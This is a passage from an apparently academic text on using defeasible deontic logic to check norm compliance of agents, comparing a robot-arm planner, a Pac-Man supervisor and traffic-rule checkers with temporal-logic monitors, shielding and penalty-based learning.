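The chain ¬eat ⊗ stop would not have worked with this scoring method. Treating a move north as obligatory makes eating the ghost obligatory too. That second obligation overrides the ban, so the chain never reaches its second element. To use chains, the supervisor would have to add the predicted effects of a move as facts, as in the cleaning-robot example.

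### Laws for a robot arm

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, did use ⊗. Their simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a 3 × 3 grid to the opposite side. A sign changes colour during the task, and the laws about the centre cell depend on it. With simpler names for the literals, the main ones are:

- R2: cube ⇒O ¬centre
- R3: redSign ⇒O centre
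- R4: greenSign ⇒P centre
- R9: P centre, P ¬centre ⇒O ¬moving
- R10: cube ⇒O ¬centre ⊗ exitCentre
- Priorities: R4 > R2 and R4 > R10

When the sign is yellow, the arm must first take the cube to a check-in cell. The sign then turns green if the cube has stayed out of the centre and red if it has not.

The arm sees only a camera image and the position of its own joints. A neural network called a world model predicts the result of each push, and a smaller program reads the cube's position from that prediction. The planner compares sequences of up to three pushes, carries out the first push of the best sequence and starts again. Waldner and colleagues ran 400 episodes for each way of treating the laws:

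| Treatment of violations | Reached the goal | Kept the whole cube out of illegal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the laws | 99.8% | about 11% |
| Count each violation as a cost | 95.8% | about 45% |
| Rule out pushes with a predicted violation | 66.2% | 64.7% |

Ruling out violations made the arm obey the laws much more often, but it reached the goal less often because it could no longer stop the cube by committing a violation that turned the sign red. When given the cube's true position instead of a prediction, the arm obeyed the laws 93% of the time, so most of its failures to obey came from perception errors.

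The second element of R10 gives the arm a new goal, the nearest legal cell. A further experiment tested this by adding, midway through each episode, a law that sent the cube back to its starting cell. The sign also changed, and the centre became illegal again. In 152 episodes the cube was in the centre at that moment, and in 112 of these it had been there legally under a green sign. With R10, the cube was out of the centre by the next step in 114 of the 152 episodes. The arm did not need retraining, which is an advantage of keeping the laws separate from what the agent has learned.

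The experiment provides less evidence about compensation. R2 stays in force alongside R10 and has no repair, so under the logic of violations, exiting the centre would still leave the situation non-ideal. The guarded rule "centre, O ¬centre ⇒O exitCentre" would have produced the same movements.

### Speed and repeated grounding

Reasoning is fast enough when the theory is small. SPINdle checked a Pac-Man position in 1.1 milliseconds on average, using a theory that rarely had more than 50 rules. The robot's reasoner took 16.6 milliseconds per verdict, but this hardly mattered because planning each push took 12.5 seconds.

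A checker for a car has less time, since it would have to finish within 50 milliseconds to keep up with the Queensland simulator. The robot's reasoner could produce three verdicts in that time. When no move complied with the norms, Pac-Man's supervisor took 45.6 milliseconds on average, and up to 114, to score the moves. It would therefore be most likely to miss the deadline when every available action violates a norm.

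The Pac-Man theory stays small because the translator grounds the rules again at every move and creates only the instances relevant to Pac-Man's current position. The maze has 220 cells, and for each of Pac-Man's five possible actions, a ghost could be dangerously close in up to five cells. Grounding these rules for the whole maze would produce up to 5,500 instances per ghost, compared with at most 25 for the current position. Neufeld and colleagues found that generating rules this way was faster than giving SPINdle all of them. The drawback is that ordinary program code selects the rules the reasoner receives, so a mistake in that code can remove a norm without any sign in the proof.

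Gathering the facts may take longer than reasoning with them. If all 694 Queensland queries ran for every record, the database would have to answer almost 14,000 a second. Many apply only to particular manoeuvres, so the actual rate would be lower, but Bhuiyan and colleagues report no running times.

### Missing facts and errors in perception

A repair requires a proved violation. If the cleaning robot's door sensor fails, its entry into the restricted room can't be proved, so the robot has no duty to leave. The drafter can add the default "sensorFailed ⇒ enter", but the robot will then abandon its work whenever the sensor fails, even in rooms where it is allowed to be.

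The Pac-Man supervisor uses a similar default. The ghosts move at random, so the supervisor counts a move as eating a ghost if Pac-Man and the ghost could end up in the same cell. This prevents most accidents but also forbids some moves that would have been harmless.

Wrong facts are harder to deal with than missing ones, because the logic treats every fact as certain. The cells were 13.3 cm wide, and the robot's estimate of the cube's position was off by 3.1 cm on average and by more than 19 cm in the worst 1% of cases. The agent that ruled out violations derived a duty to leave the centre 129 times, and in 68 of these the cube was not there. Its reasoning was correct each time, but because of the position errors the arm had to repair violations that had not happened.

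Waldner and colleagues reduced the problem by treating the cube as 4 cm larger on every side than it was. The share of episodes without a violation rose from 64.7% to 88.7%, and the arm reached its goal more often. The margin could not grow much further, because a 9 cm cube has only 4.3 cm to spare in a 13.3 cm cell. A margin above 4.3 cm would close off the four cells beside the centre if the whole cube also has to stay on the grid.

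Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. Suppose each check in the Queensland system had a 0.1% chance of wrongly reporting a violation, independently of the others. A legal manoeuvre with 222 records would then have a 20% chance of counting as illegal. Requiring several violations in a row would remove most of these false alarms, but would also have missed the car that ignored an approaching vehicle in only one record.

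A literal can be ambiguous even when the measurements are accurate. "Not in the centre" could apply to the midpoint of the cube or to the whole cube. When Waldner and colleagues rescored the same episodes using only the midpoint, compliance with R2 rose from 65.5% to 94.8%. Westhofen and colleagues call the general difficulty of matching a system's interpretation of a traffic rule to the legal one the congruence problem. Waldner and colleagues propose publishing each rule with the exact measurement its drafters had in mind. Legislators would then have to settle questions that they now leave to engineers and courts.

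### Conflicts and trade-offs

Suppose a car must keep out of the bus lane and must also make way for an ambulance, which it can do only by entering the bus lane. If neither rule has priority, the logic derives neither obligation. A checker that permits whatever isn't forbidden will then let the car stay in front of the ambulance.

The robot laws deliberately include such a conflict. Under a red sign, R2 forbids the centre and R3 requires it, so the cube is weakly permitted both to be there and not to be there. R9 then stops the cube. Stopping is sensible for a cube on a table, but a stopped car would still block the ambulance.

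The effect of R9 also depends on which kind of permission P means. Under the usual definition of weak permission, R9 would stop the cube under a green sign as well, because the cube may then enter the centre but doesn't have to. Under strong permission, R9 would not apply under a red sign, because R2 and R3 are not permissive rules. The cube did move under green signs, so the program must have used a narrower kind of weak permission.

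Setting a priority is the better remedy for the ambulance case, but someone has to find the conflict first. A checker can report every pair of applicable rules that block each other, which takes little computation. A lawyer then has to decide which rule should take priority.

Priorities don't help when two norms are compatible in general but the agent can't obey both. Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, note that automated cars sometimes have to break a traffic rule in order to drive safely. Suppose that a fallen branch blocks the road, and the car can either cross a solid line or pass too close to a cyclist. (Suppose also that it cannot stop in time.) The rules are:

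- ⇒O ¬crossLine ⊗ signal
- ⇒O ¬passClose ⊗ slowDown

Crossing the line and signalling violates one element of its chain, as does passing close to the cyclist and slowing down. As with the late library return and the assault, the order within each chain doesn't show which violation is more serious.

The Pac-Man score has the same weakness, and because it counts rules, it can also give a norm twice the weight if the drafter happened to write it as two rules instead of one.

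Numerical penalties can express what the order leaves out. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes a version of the Pac-Man supervisor in answer set programming. The supervisor's weak constraints are conditions that a solution may violate for a stated penalty, and the solver looks for the solution with the lowest total penalty. One version of the robot's planner likewise adds a penalty for each illegal push, equal to 6.7 cm of distance from the goal.

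Someone has to choose these numbers, and the choice greatly affects compliance. At 6.7 cm, the arm kept the whole cube out of the forbidden centre in only about 45% of episodes. A single penalty for every violation would also treat the solid line and the cyclist alike, so each norm needs its own weight, which the drafter must be able to defend.

### Looking ahead

The Pac-Man supervisor checks one move at a time, so it can allow a series of legal moves that leaves Pac-Man between two scared ghosts with no legal move left. It also fails to detect the problem when Pac-Man and a ghost reach a power pellet together. The ghost becomes scared and Pac-Man eats it in the same step, but the ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so nothing forbade the move.

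Neufeld and colleagues tried adding norms against entering dangerous places. When they forbade the power pellets themselves, the ghosts never became scared, so the agent ate none in 1,000 games. But it won only 13.9% of those games, although it can win without the pellets. The learned policy did not account for the forbidden moves, so the agent kept trying to go through the blocked cells and sometimes stood still until a ghost caught it.

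More selective norms reduced the share of games won by less. In the version of the game that protects only the blue ghost, a rule against entering a few risky places left that share at about 90%. Someone has to study the violations to identify those places, which is more feasible in a fixed maze than on a public road.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* uses the supervisor to guide the agent's learning with the norms, as well as to check its moves afterwards. The learning method could not handle the full game, so most of the tests use a smaller maze with one ghost. Training also has to start again when the norms change, which the separate supervisor was partly meant to avoid.

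The robot arm's planner looks up to three pushes ahead without retraining. Planning takes 12.5 seconds per push and uses only the existing rules, so it can't predict a change in the law. In the experiment with the added law, the planner could not have predicted that the arm's green sign would lose its effect.

### Remembering past violations

An extension depends only on the current facts. Once the cleaning robot has left the restricted room, new sensor readings don't show that it was ever there. The surrounding program therefore has to store any information that later rules use.

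Both agent studies use facts that persist from one step to the next. The robot laws use "visited(4)", which records that the cube has been in the centre and determines whether the sign later turns red. In one Pac-Man variant, the fact "violated" lifts the ban on eating ghosts for the rest of the game after the first offence. Over 1,000 games, the agent committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts, compared with about 43 ghosts under the ordinary ban. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the extra violations to the effect on the agent's learning of the points it collected for ghosts it could now legally eat. They suggest withholding the rewards that follow from a violation.

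Persistent facts can also make one repair count for several violations. Suppose the robot can't leave the restricted room on Monday and reports to security. If "report" is still among the facts when the same thing happens on Tuesday, the checker will treat the new violation as already repaired. Using separate literals for each incident solves this, but it increases the number of rules after grounding, and the program has to decide when to delete old literals. *Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic*, by Chan, Li and colleagues, builds on a version of the logic that includes time, so the rules can refer to when something happened.

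### Explaining a decision

The logic seems to suit running agents best when it is used to explain their decisions. The robot's log records the rule behind each decision, the facts it used and the verdict. Waldner and colleagues compared those facts with the cube's true position to tell whether the perception or the reasoning had failed, and in this way discovered the 68 unnecessary duties. Neufeld and colleagues used similar reports to find the places in the maze where Pac-Man could not comply.

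The robot comparison was possible because a simulator tracks the position of every object. A real robot's log would show that it left the centre because it believed the cube was there, but checking that belief would require another sensor or a human witness.

Explanations also get worse when no action complies. A proof can show that each of Pac-Man's moves was forbidden, but the only reason for choosing one is its higher score, which would be hard to defend in court. A choice based on a reparation chain would be easier to defend because the drafter explicitly ranked the repairs.

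### Monitors built on temporal logic

The main alternative is a monitor based on temporal logic, which reads a run step by step and reports when a formula becomes false. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) mentions that researchers have written part of the German road rules in linear temporal logic (LTL). *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* uses metric temporal logic, which adds time limits, to find violations in simulated traffic. It also describes a formal method for checking that the digital rules preserve the original rules' meaning.

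These monitors handle deadlines and memory better. Take an invented rule that whoever crosses a solid line must be back in lane within five seconds:

G(crossLine → F≤5 back)

Here G means "at every moment" and F≤5 means "at some moment in the next five seconds". The monitor records the crossing and times the five seconds. Defeasible deontic logic without time needs another program to do this, but it makes exceptions easier to add, as in the privacy act example.

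Temporal logic can also control an agent before it breaks a rule. In shielding, a program uses an LTL formula to compute which actions could lead to an unsafe state, and blocks them. A shield can keep the agent out of traps such as the space between two ghosts if it has an adequate model of how the ghosts move. The program does this computation before the agent starts, whereas the Pac-Man supervisor checks each action as the agent runs. The supervisor can therefore accept new norms at any time, but it looks only one move ahead.

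In 2022 Neufeld and colleagues argued that LTL could not accommodate a duty that compensates for a violation. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) used a version of LTL for finite runs to train agents. The agent receives a penalty for each violation and learns to keep the total low. Their case studies include contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and deadlines, so the earlier objection was too strong, at least as a claim about what such a system can enforce. The agent has to learn the norms, whereas a supervisor can apply a new rule at the next step.

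The two approaches could be combined for the solid-line rule. A defeasible reasoner would apply any exceptions and pass the result to the monitor as the literal "mustReturn", and the monitor would then check G(mustReturn → F≤5 back). Developers would have to maintain a second set of rules and define exactly when "mustReturn" begins, since a reasoner that repeats it at every step would keep restarting the five seconds.
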